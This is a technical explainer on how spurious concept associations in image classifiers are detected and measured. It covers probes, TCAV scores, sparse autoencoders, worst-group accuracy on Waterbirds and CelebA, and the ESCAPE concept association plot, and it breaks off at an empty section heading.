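# Detecting and Visualising Spurious Concept Associations in Neural Networks

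## What a spurious concept association is

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples, and anything that regularly appears with a label in those examples can influence its predictions. In this field, a *concept* is a property that a person can name and that an input may or may not have, such as grass, stripes, or a hospital tag on an X-ray. A *spurious association* is a link between a concept and a class that holds in the training data but is not meaningfully related to the task. A network that relies on such a link has learned a *shortcut* and will tend to fail on inputs where the link does not hold.

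In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) took 2,600 photographs of cats and dogs and removed images until grass and people appeared mostly with dogs, and cages mostly with cats. The resulting classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time, but its errors followed this skew. It mistook cats on grass for dogs, often with high confidence, and did the same with cats pictured with a person. It also mistook dogs in cages for cats.

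### Three questions about grass

The statement that this network "has learned that grass means dog" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **Does grass accompany dogs in the data?** This is the *association*: the share of dog photographs that contain grass, minus the share of cat photographs that do. Anyone with labelled images can count it, without touching the network.
- **Can a simple classifier predict grass from the network's activations?** Activations are the numbers the network computes at one layer for one image. The simple classifier is a *probe*, and its success measures *decodability*.
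- **Does the output depend on grass?** This is *reliance*. The direct test is to change the grass, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures a network's reliance on a concept with a spurious score. The score is how often adding the concept to an image changes the network's prediction to the suspect class, using only images that lack the concept and that the network does not already assign to that class. In the paper's experiments, a network counted as relying on the concept if its score was above 0.85, and as normal only if its score was below 0.1 for every concept and class.

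Decodability is the easiest of the three to mistake for something else. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network on photographs of skin lesions and then examined it using images into which they had inserted an artificial microscope lens. The network had never met this artefact in training. They then varied only the *auditing dataset*, the labelled examples on which they computed the scores, so that the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose with it, up to 12 percent of the total importance shared among all the concepts. The network was the same one throughout, so the rise came from the auditing data. (Strictly, the absence of the lens from training rules out a learned shortcut, not every accidental sensitivity to an odd-looking border.)

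The lens should be somewhat decodable here, since it is in the picture and the early layers encode much of the picture's content. According to the variance-splitting method that Rane and colleagues propose, the trace of the lens faded in the later layers of the clean network but persisted up to the output in a network trained with the lens as a shortcut. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more general problem. Many probes can reach the same accuracy by picking out different directions in the activations, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these directions, if any, the network uses.

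A network can also use a concept that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activations that correspond to the objects changed the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A probe score alone therefore doesn't establish whether a network uses a concept.

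### Links between concepts, and links to misclassifications

Grass can also occur with concepts other than dogs. In the skewed cat and dog data, grass and people both appear with dogs, so they will tend to appear together across the whole collection. If the network relies only on grass, a score that treats each concept separately may still flag people because they appear with grass. This is a *false alarm*, in which a concept is flagged as a shortcut but the network does not rely on it. Rane and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging, where a model that relies on a participant's sex can also seem to rely on income or body mass index. They also produced the problem deliberately, using the skin-lesion network that relied on the microscope lens. They added a timestamp, absent from all training data, to more and more of the images with a lens, and the probe's score for the timestamp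 rose with the overlap.

A concept can also be linked to misclassifications, which Ahn and colleagues distinguish from its link to a class. They use "association" for how strongly grass is linked to dogs in the training data, and "attribution" for how far grass accounts for cats being misclassified as dogs. Practitioners usually start from misclassifications because they are visible. But many misclassified cats on grass only suggest that grass is the cause. Cats photographed outdoors may also be smaller in the frame or half hidden, and either could mislead the network.

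The name given to a concept is also a guess at what the classifier learned. One of the two experts Ahn and colleagues interviewed noticed that some pictures of misclassified cats included people, and suspected that the classifier was confusing human skin with pale fur. The images that scored highest for "person" were largely of white and yellow cats. The top images for "cage" included floor tiles, leashes and rugs, which suggests that the classifier had learned something like "grid or stripes".

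### Misleading and missing associations

In Ahn and colleagues' terms, grass is a *misleading* association because it appears disproportionately in one class, so its presence biases the network towards that class even when the image belongs to the other. They call a pattern that belongs to a class but that the network never learned a *missing* association. If the training set has no black cats, the network may label black cats as dogs, and it may misclassify white dogs for the same reason.

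The boundary between misleading and missing associations is not sharp. If the training set has black dogs and no black cats, black fur is perfectly associated with dogs, so the missing association is also a misleading one. If it has no black animals at all, there is no association to find and the network has to extrapolate. In practice, the two kinds differ in how a person would notice them. Anyone who looks through the dog photographs can see the grass, but somebody has to think of black cats to discover that there are none.

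### Why spuriousness depends on the task

Adebayo and colleagues state explicitly that deciding whether an association is spurious requires domain expertise. No count or correlation can establish it. They use the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. If the tag appears mainly on images of young children, it predicts the age label very well, but it has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Recognising this takes knowledge of radiology and of how hospitals label their films.

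Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, build this dependence into a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and someone designates which features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and another feature is spurious. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, require that a spurious attribute not be predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues disagree, because a spurious correlation can be perfect in the data at hand. This seems right, since a model would be especially likely to rely on a tag that appeared on every child's X-ray and no others.

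Under their definition, whether an association is spurious depends on the task. The water behind a bird is spurious for a classifier meant to recognise waterbirds by their anatomy, but for one meant to recognise habitats, the water is relevant and the bird is spurious. They also separate associations by origin. The link between waterbirds and water is *world-induced*, because waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. If only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link between waterbirds and the signature is *sampling-induced*. Gathering more photographs at random should weaken the link with the signature but not the link with water.

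Researchers use the word "spurious" in different senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 (4 percent) used a causal definition. Papers more often used the word for correlations that fail to generalise to new data (44 percent), that are irrelevant to the task (36 percent), that do harm (28 percent) or that a human would not use (18 percent). A paper could count in more than one category.

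The causal definition would still require judgement. Bell and Wang note that the height of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a forecaster could predict one from the other quite well. Their harder case is the tench, a type of fish. Most photographs of tench in ImageNet, a standard image collection, also show the angler holding the fish. The angler is not part of the fish, but a person glancing at the photograph might well use him as a clue.

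### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

Researchers often call shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that was famous around 1900 for appearing to count. Hans was actually responding to the faces of his questioners.

The best-known machine equivalent is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained it this way on purpose in *Why Should I Trust You?*, to see whether people would notice, though retellings tend to present it as a discovery. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue after seeing only the predictions, and 25 did after seeing which parts of each image had led to the answer.

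Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found shortcuts that nobody had planted. They examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright mark. One of the models, an older type of classifier built on Fisher vectors, relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The other model, a neural network, did not rely on the tag even though its training data contained the same association, and its prediction for horse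 pictures barely changed when the tag was removed.

The neural network used a different shortcut. The researchers had padded the borders of images to make them square, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used that border as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly changed its output. Manual inspection of the network's explanations for all 20 classes had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they grouped the explanations automatically.

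### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Later work needed test cases in which the suspect concept was labelled on every image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues supplied two that much of the field still uses in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). For *Waterbirds*, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. For *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the correlated concept is gender. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust without group labels.

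| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
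| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any one combination of class and concept:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* ÷ images in *g*)

Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained with the standard method had an average accuracy of 97.3 percent on Waterbirds, but 60.0 percent on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 percent.

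The table shows how both numbers can be true. A rule based only on the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95 percent, and wrong on every bird in an unusual place. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so an unweighted average would expose such a rule. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for 1.2 percent of the average. On CelebA, a network could misclassify all 180 blond men in the test set and still score 99.1 percent.

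Low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut, because a group with 56 training images might be hard for lack of examples. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50, 95 or 100 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9 to 73.8 to 38.4 percent, but all three networks scored about 94 percent on birds against plain grey. Even the network trained without any waterbirds on land could recognise the birds, so its low worst-group accuracy came from the background overriding the bird.

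Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training procedure, even when the data stay the same. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent instead of 60.0 percent, while average accuracy was still 93.8 percent. The strength of an association in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular network relies on it.

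### Why ordinary test data can hide a shortcut

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. This test data comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same associations, so relying on them raises a network's test score. Ribeiro and colleagues showed how this can mislead developers who are choosing between models. They trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, one on the original text and one after removing many of the words that would not help with text from other sources. The classifier trained on the original text was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0).

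Better models still have this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. ImageNet accuracy correlated fairly well with worst-group accuracy on CelebA (a rank correlation of 0.68), but much less with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.27). UrbanCars is a set of composite images that pair each type of car with every combination of background and nearby object, so either cue, or both, may point to the wrong type. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0 and 85.0 percent had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on UrbanCars. When models differed only in size, the larger one did worse on UrbanCars about as often as it did better.

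## How concepts are found inside a network and scored

To test whether a network relies on grass, an analyst first needs to find how the network represents grass. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so most methods treat a layer's activations as a vector and assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, represented by a *concept vector*. Under this assumption, the more grass an image contains, the further its activations lie along the direction for grass.

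### Averages, boundaries and probes

The simplest concept vector is the average of one layer's activations over examples of the concept. For grass, the analyst cuts patches of grass out of photographs, resizes them to fit the network's input and runs them through the network. Another image scores highly for grass if its activations at that layer point in nearly the same direction as the average. The score is usually the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

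A plain mean also contains whatever all images have in common, so many methods subtract the mean for examples without the concept:

concept vector = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

*ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions behind a prediction, builds its concept vectors using masked regions that show the concept as positive examples and regions that show other concepts as negative ones.

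Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a classifier instead. To represent stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the activations of both sets at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns weights **v** and an offset *b* so that **v** · **z** + *b* is positive for the activations **z** of striped pictures and negative for those of the random pictures. The vector **v** is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two sides. They called **v** a *concept activation vector*, a name researchers now also use for differences of means.

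A made-up layer with two activations shows how the methods can differ. The first activation is 1 if the image shows a dog's ears, the second is 1 if it shows grass, and both are otherwise 0. If dog ears appear in 90 percent of the auditing images with grass and 10 percent of those without, the difference of means is (0.9, 1) − (0.1, 0) = (0.8, 1), so the "grass" vector has a large dog-ear component. A linear classifier can find the correct direction, (0, 1), because the second activation separates the images perfectly. But if the grass activation were noisy, the ears would help predict grass, so the classifier would use them too.

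In real networks the two methods often agree. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed that ridge regression, a common linear classifier, gives approximately the difference of means (up to a scale factor) when the two sets of examples are equally large and the penalty on large weights is strong. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) also found that the two kinds of vector were very similar in ResNet50, a standard image network.

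Researchers call the same classifier a *probe* when they use it for its accuracy rather than its direction. Probes don't have to be linear, and a more powerful one can recover information stored in a more complex form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe would measure all the information the activations carry about the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

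The methods so far need examples of the concept. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations **x** as a combination of a few features out of many:

**z** = σ(W_enc(**x** − **b**)), **x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**

Here **z** lists how active each feature is, and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. The list is usually much longer than **x**, but training keeps most of it at zero. One common version minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in **z**:

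‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so every feature has a candidate concept vector. Ideally, the activations for an image of a dog on a lawn would be a weighted sum of a "grass" direction, a "floppy ear" direction and little else. A person still has to name the features, typically by looking at the images that activate each one most.

Sparse autoencoders can work well on images. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on ImageNet, without concept labels, found features that matched labelled objects in the ADE20K image collection. The autoencoders beat simpler methods of decomposing activations on almost all measures.

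*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several known failures. One concept can split across features, so that "striped belly" becomes a feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can fail to activate on cases that a more specialised feature covers. Concepts that occur together can also merge into one feature. This is the most awkward failure when looking for spurious associations, because if grass and dogs nearly always appear together, there may be no separate grass feature to examine.

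It is also hard to know whether an autoencoder has found the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent, although all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. On a real language model, autoencoders with some components held at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). The fact that a feature looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

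### The TCAV score

A concept vector doesn't yet say anything about the network's output. Kim and colleagues connected the two with a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". They divide the network at the chosen layer. Call the first part *f*, which turns an image *x* into activations, and the second part *h*, which turns activations into the score for one class, such as "dog". Now move the activations a small distance ε along the concept vector and see how much the class score changes per unit of movement:

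S(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε**v**) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] ÷ ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**

The last step is the standard formula for a derivative along a direction. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the class score rises with each activation, and the dot product adds up these rates, weighted by the entries of the concept vector. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then S(*x*) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a step of 0.01 towards the concept raises the class score by about 0.0014.

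There is one such derivative for each image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (images of the class with S(*x*) > 0) ÷ (images of the class)

Here are invented derivatives of the "dog" score for five photographs of dogs:

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
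| Grass | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Snout | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.64 |
| Collar | 5.0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

The score counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their size, so grass and snout get the same score although the average derivative for snout is 164 times as large. The collar gets a low score despite having the largest single effect in the table. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the same could happen with golf balls, where "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Kim and colleagues themselves noted that one could use a measure that includes size.

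They also recognised that any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. They therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5, the neutral value. This test removes meaningless vectors, but it can't distinguish a vector for grass from a vector for something that regularly appears with grass, since both would give consistent scores.

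Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that the score can stay unstable even as the vector stabilises. If a concept has no real influence, its estimated derivative falls slightly above or below zero by chance, so each image's contribution to the score remains random however many examples there are.

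To fix this, they replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(S(*x*) ÷ τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the uncertainty in that image's derivative. With τ = 1 for every image in the table, grass scores 0.50, snout 0.86 and collar 0.60. These scores look much more sensible, but they measure confidence in the sign of an effect, and its size matters only relative to τ. If τ were 0.001, grass would score 0.8 again.

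A derivative also describes only the effect of a small change from the image's current activations. A class score can level off once there is plenty of evidence for the class, leaving even an important concept with a derivative near zero. De Santis and colleagues therefore add up derivatives along a path from blank activations to the image's actual ones. For an image of an ox misclassified as a dalmatian, they attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted".

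The results also depend on the choice of layer. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the concept "dog" on ResNet50, moving towards the dog vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time and those of most other classes near 50 percent of the time. But at several late layers, the dog breeds didn't stand out from the other classes.

### Where the concepts come from

TCAV can only score the concepts it is given. In the original version, a person names them and supplies examples, sometimes as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Kim and colleagues used this method to find that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Naming concepts in advance lets an auditor test a particular suspicion, including one about something absent from the training data, such as the black cats of the previous section. But it misses concepts that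 nobody thinks to name, and few people would have proposed plain blue padding as a concept for aeroplanes.

The examples used to define a concept can also include unintended content. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to guess concepts by cutting them out of the images. Its method, ACE, took 50 images of a class and divided each three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. It resized the segments, ran them through the network, grouped those with similar activations and gave each group a TCAV score. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48.

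ACE discards segments that don't fit a large enough group. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van, which the method drops as unrelated to the class. This keeps the groups coherent, but it would also drop a rare cue that mattered a great deal in the few images with it. A concept that isn't a region, such as blur or camera angle, would be hard to isolate as a segment. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) adds that the segmentation ignores the network, so the segments may not be meaningful units for it.

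Concepts found automatically do not always make sense to people. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) responded by having a person label patches while a small classifier learned the concept and suggested which patches to label next. The person no longer has to think up concepts without help, but still has to notice them.

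Concepts can also come from a vision-language model, which is trained to match images with text. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe a growing body of work that obtains concept vectors this way, and cite evidence that a linear map can often convert a vector from one model's activations to another's. But where the map fits badly, the vector may not correspond to anything in the network under audit. The concepts proposed by such a model would probably also be skewed towards things that people commonly mention in captions, which are unlikely to include a hospital's own film tag.

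Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts, but a person must interpret thousands of features afterwards. If the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues are a guide, the autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts. Like segmentation, they can't discover a concept that is missing from the images they are given.

### How the auditing dataset changes the explanation

The choice of images can change the result even when the network and the list of concepts are fixed. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two datasets with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same network, a classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

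The concepts found in a network can depend on the dataset used to look for them. When each scene was explained as a weighted sum of concepts, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs were important for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. When 123 individual neurons were labelled with the concept that each responded to most, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

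The concept vectors also differed between datasets. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal, and the average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1. The vectors still detected their concepts reasonably well within their own datasets, with an average AUC of 92 percent on ADE20k and 88 percent on Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it.) The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

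This test covered only one scene classifier, and some of the disagreement may arise only because equally accurate probes can pick out different directions. When there are many activations and few examples, many directions can separate the examples equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate their training images perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without.

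Later work nevertheless supports the main finding, and the 2025 analysis by Schnoor and colleagues helps explain it. On average, a difference-of-means vector equals the mean for the concept images minus the mean for the other images, so choosing different "other" images directly changes the vector. Using more images reduces the random error, but the vector still converges to a value specific to that dataset. The lens experiment by Rane and colleagues shows that probes depend on the dataset in a similar way.

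Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much a probe can depend on things that usually appear alongside its concept. They trained a probe for horses, collected 50 images without horses that it mistook for horses, and used those images as the positive examples for a second probe. Across the 148 concepts, probes made this way detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 percent, against 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two kinds of probe vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Vectors trained to match the outline of the object picked up less background, such as water for boats and grass for horses.

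Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an auditing dataset that resembles the training data, but this has a drawback for someone looking for shortcuts. If grass accompanies dogs in the training data, it will do so in a similar auditing dataset too, and the vector for grass will partly represent dogs. A dataset in which grass is equally common with dogs and cats would give a vector more specific to grass, even though the dataset resembles the training data less.

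### Why decodability does not imply reliance

Even a clean concept vector and an accurate probe do not show whether the network relies on the concept, because the probe and the rest of the network are separate functions of the same activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this disconnect as a main limitation of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

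In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can find a concept that a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version saw only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help, and another saw the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. In one design, a probe recovered tense with 82.8 percent accuracy from the first version and 82.9 percent from the second. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting from random word vectors reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

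A probe can appear to find a concept that the activations don't contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on activations that excluded a concept entirely. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with the main task in the data, but it rose as the correlation increased.

TCAV goes further than a probe because it involves the network's output, and Schnoor and colleagues present it as the test of whether the network uses a concept. But any fault in the concept vector also affects the TCAV score. In the earlier example, the layer has one activation for ears and one for grass. If the "dog" score equals the ears activation, grass has no effect on it. The gradient is then (1, 0), so the derivative along the correct grass vector, (0, 1), is zero. But along the vector from the skewed auditing dataset, (0.8,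 1), the derivative is 0.8 for every image, which gives grass a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming these by other means such as causal interventions. One such intervention is *ablation*, which here means removing the concept's direction from the activations and measuring what changes. The result also depends on which vector is used for the concept. For a dog on grass, with activations (1, 1), removing the grass direction (0.8, 1) leaves about (0.12, −0.10). The "dog" score falls from 1 to 0.12 because this also removes most of the ear activation. Replacing the grass in the photograph would have left the score at 1.

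## The concept association plot: how it is computed and read

ESCAPE's *concept association plot* positions each concept using two measurements. The horizontal position represents how strongly the concept is associated with one of two classes over the other in the training images, and the vertical position represents how much it appears to contribute to misclassifications. The plot combines measurements of the data and the network because an association in the data doesn't show how the network uses a concept, and a TCAV score doesn't show where the network might have learned it. Grass would look suspicious if it were strongly associated with dogs and also seemed to raise the "dog" score of misclassified cats.

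### From a misclassified cat to a named concept

Someone has to define the concepts before the plot can show them, so most of the work precedes plotting. In the workflow Ahn and colleagues propose, the user diagnoses where the network fails, identifies a suspect concept, validates the suspicion on the plot, and then decides whether to weaken the association.

Diagnosis begins with a confusion matrix, a table of actual classes against predicted ones. In each misclassification cell, a pink circle shows the number of errors, and a dark red circle inside it shows the number made with high confidence. ESCAPE measures confident errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value. If the network calls a cat a dog with probability 0.9, the score is 0.81. With probability 0.55, it is 0.30.

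The user then picks two classes and sees the test images as circles on a flat map, where images with similar activations lie close together. Selecting a region sorts its images into four panels by true and predicted class. If the classes are cats and dogs, the panels show cats classified as cats, cats classified as dogs, dogs classified as cats and dogs classified as dogs. If the cats classified as dogs are mostly on grass and the cats classified as cats are not, it is worth testing whether the network associates grass with dogs.

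To define grass as a concept, the user has ESCAPE cut the images into segments. Clicking on one segment of grass also selects its ten nearest neighbours. The user then deletes any that don't belong and names the concept. The concept vector is the average of the selected segments' activations. In the experiments, the activations came from the 14th of 16 blocks in a ResNet50 network, where each image is represented as an 8 × 8 grid with 2,048 numbers in every cell.

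This needs no captions or concept labels, but it covers only concepts that somebody notices. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a dataset, then sorting them into target, context and bias types by their meaning and their correlation with the class labels. In *VibE* (2025), a person still forms and checks the hypotheses, but the work is organised around subgroups of the data that share some meaningful property.

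### Aligning patches with whole photographs

The score for one image and one concept starts as the cosine similarity between the image's activations **v**ₓ and the concept vector **v**_c:

association = (**v**ₓ · **v**_c) ÷ (‖**v**ₓ‖ ‖**v**_c‖)

Cosine similarity between raw average activations can make very different concepts look the same. Suppose a layer has two activations, both of which average 10 across all images. If the grass patches average (11, 10) and the cage patches average (10, 11), the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.995. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the overall average of 10, which both concepts share.

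ESCAPE therefore standardises the images first, subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then applies the same means and standard deviations to the patches, so both are in the same coordinates. With standard deviations of 1, the example's concept vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity drops to zero. Some of the problem may remain, because an enlarged patch also differs from a whole photograph in ways unrelated to grass, such as blur, and these differences would stay in every concept vector.

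Ahn and colleagues adopt the account of the problem in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020), but only part of its solution. Chen and colleagues argue that standardising isn't enough when activations are correlated, because the images then form an elongated cloud and two unrelated concepts can lie in the same general direction from its centre. For example, if two standardised activations have a correlation of 0.9, concepts with the vectors (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) have a similarity of 0.98. Removing the correlation reduces it to 0.62.

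Chen and colleagues remove such correlations with a module that replaces one of the network's normalisation layers and rotates the result so that each chosen concept gets its own axis. This changes the network and requires up to one more pass through the training data. ESCAPE leaves the network unchanged, which suits an audit, but its concepts can still overlap for reasons unrelated to what they depict.

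The cosine also depends on how much of the picture a concept fills. The patches fill the whole frame, so the vector for grass represents grass everywhere. Suppose every grid cell has equal weight and cells without the concept have nothing in common with it. A photograph with grass in a quarter of its cells would score 0.25 for "grass". A photograph with a copyright tag in a single cell would score about 0.02 for "tag", even if the network relied completely on the tag.

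### Ranking the images for each concept

ESCAPE next ranks the images for each concept in two ways. The *raw* ranking orders them by cosine similarity. The *exclusive* ranking favours images in which the concept stands out from the other concepts. To build it, ESCAPE takes each image's scores for all the concepts, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then assigns each image to its top concept and orders the images within each concept.

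The scores below are invented, with the last column standardised across the three concepts:

| Image | Grass | Person | Cage | Standardised grass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone on a lawn | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Dog on a lawn with its owner | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The raw ranking for grass puts the image of the dog with its owner first, although the person is almost as prominent as the grass. The exclusive ranking moves the image of the dog alone above it, as intended, but ranks the cat on the sofa equally high despite hardly any sign of grass. This happens because standardising keeps the pattern of an image's scores but discards their overall size. Neither ranking is therefore good enough alone.

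Exclusivity also depends on which other concepts the user has defined. If someone added "leash" and it scored 0.65 for the photograph of the dog with its owner, that photograph would leave the grass list. Grass could then move on the plot even though the network and the images had not changed. With only two concepts, the standardised score of the top one is the same for every image, so all images tie in the exclusive ranking.

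### Combining the two rankings

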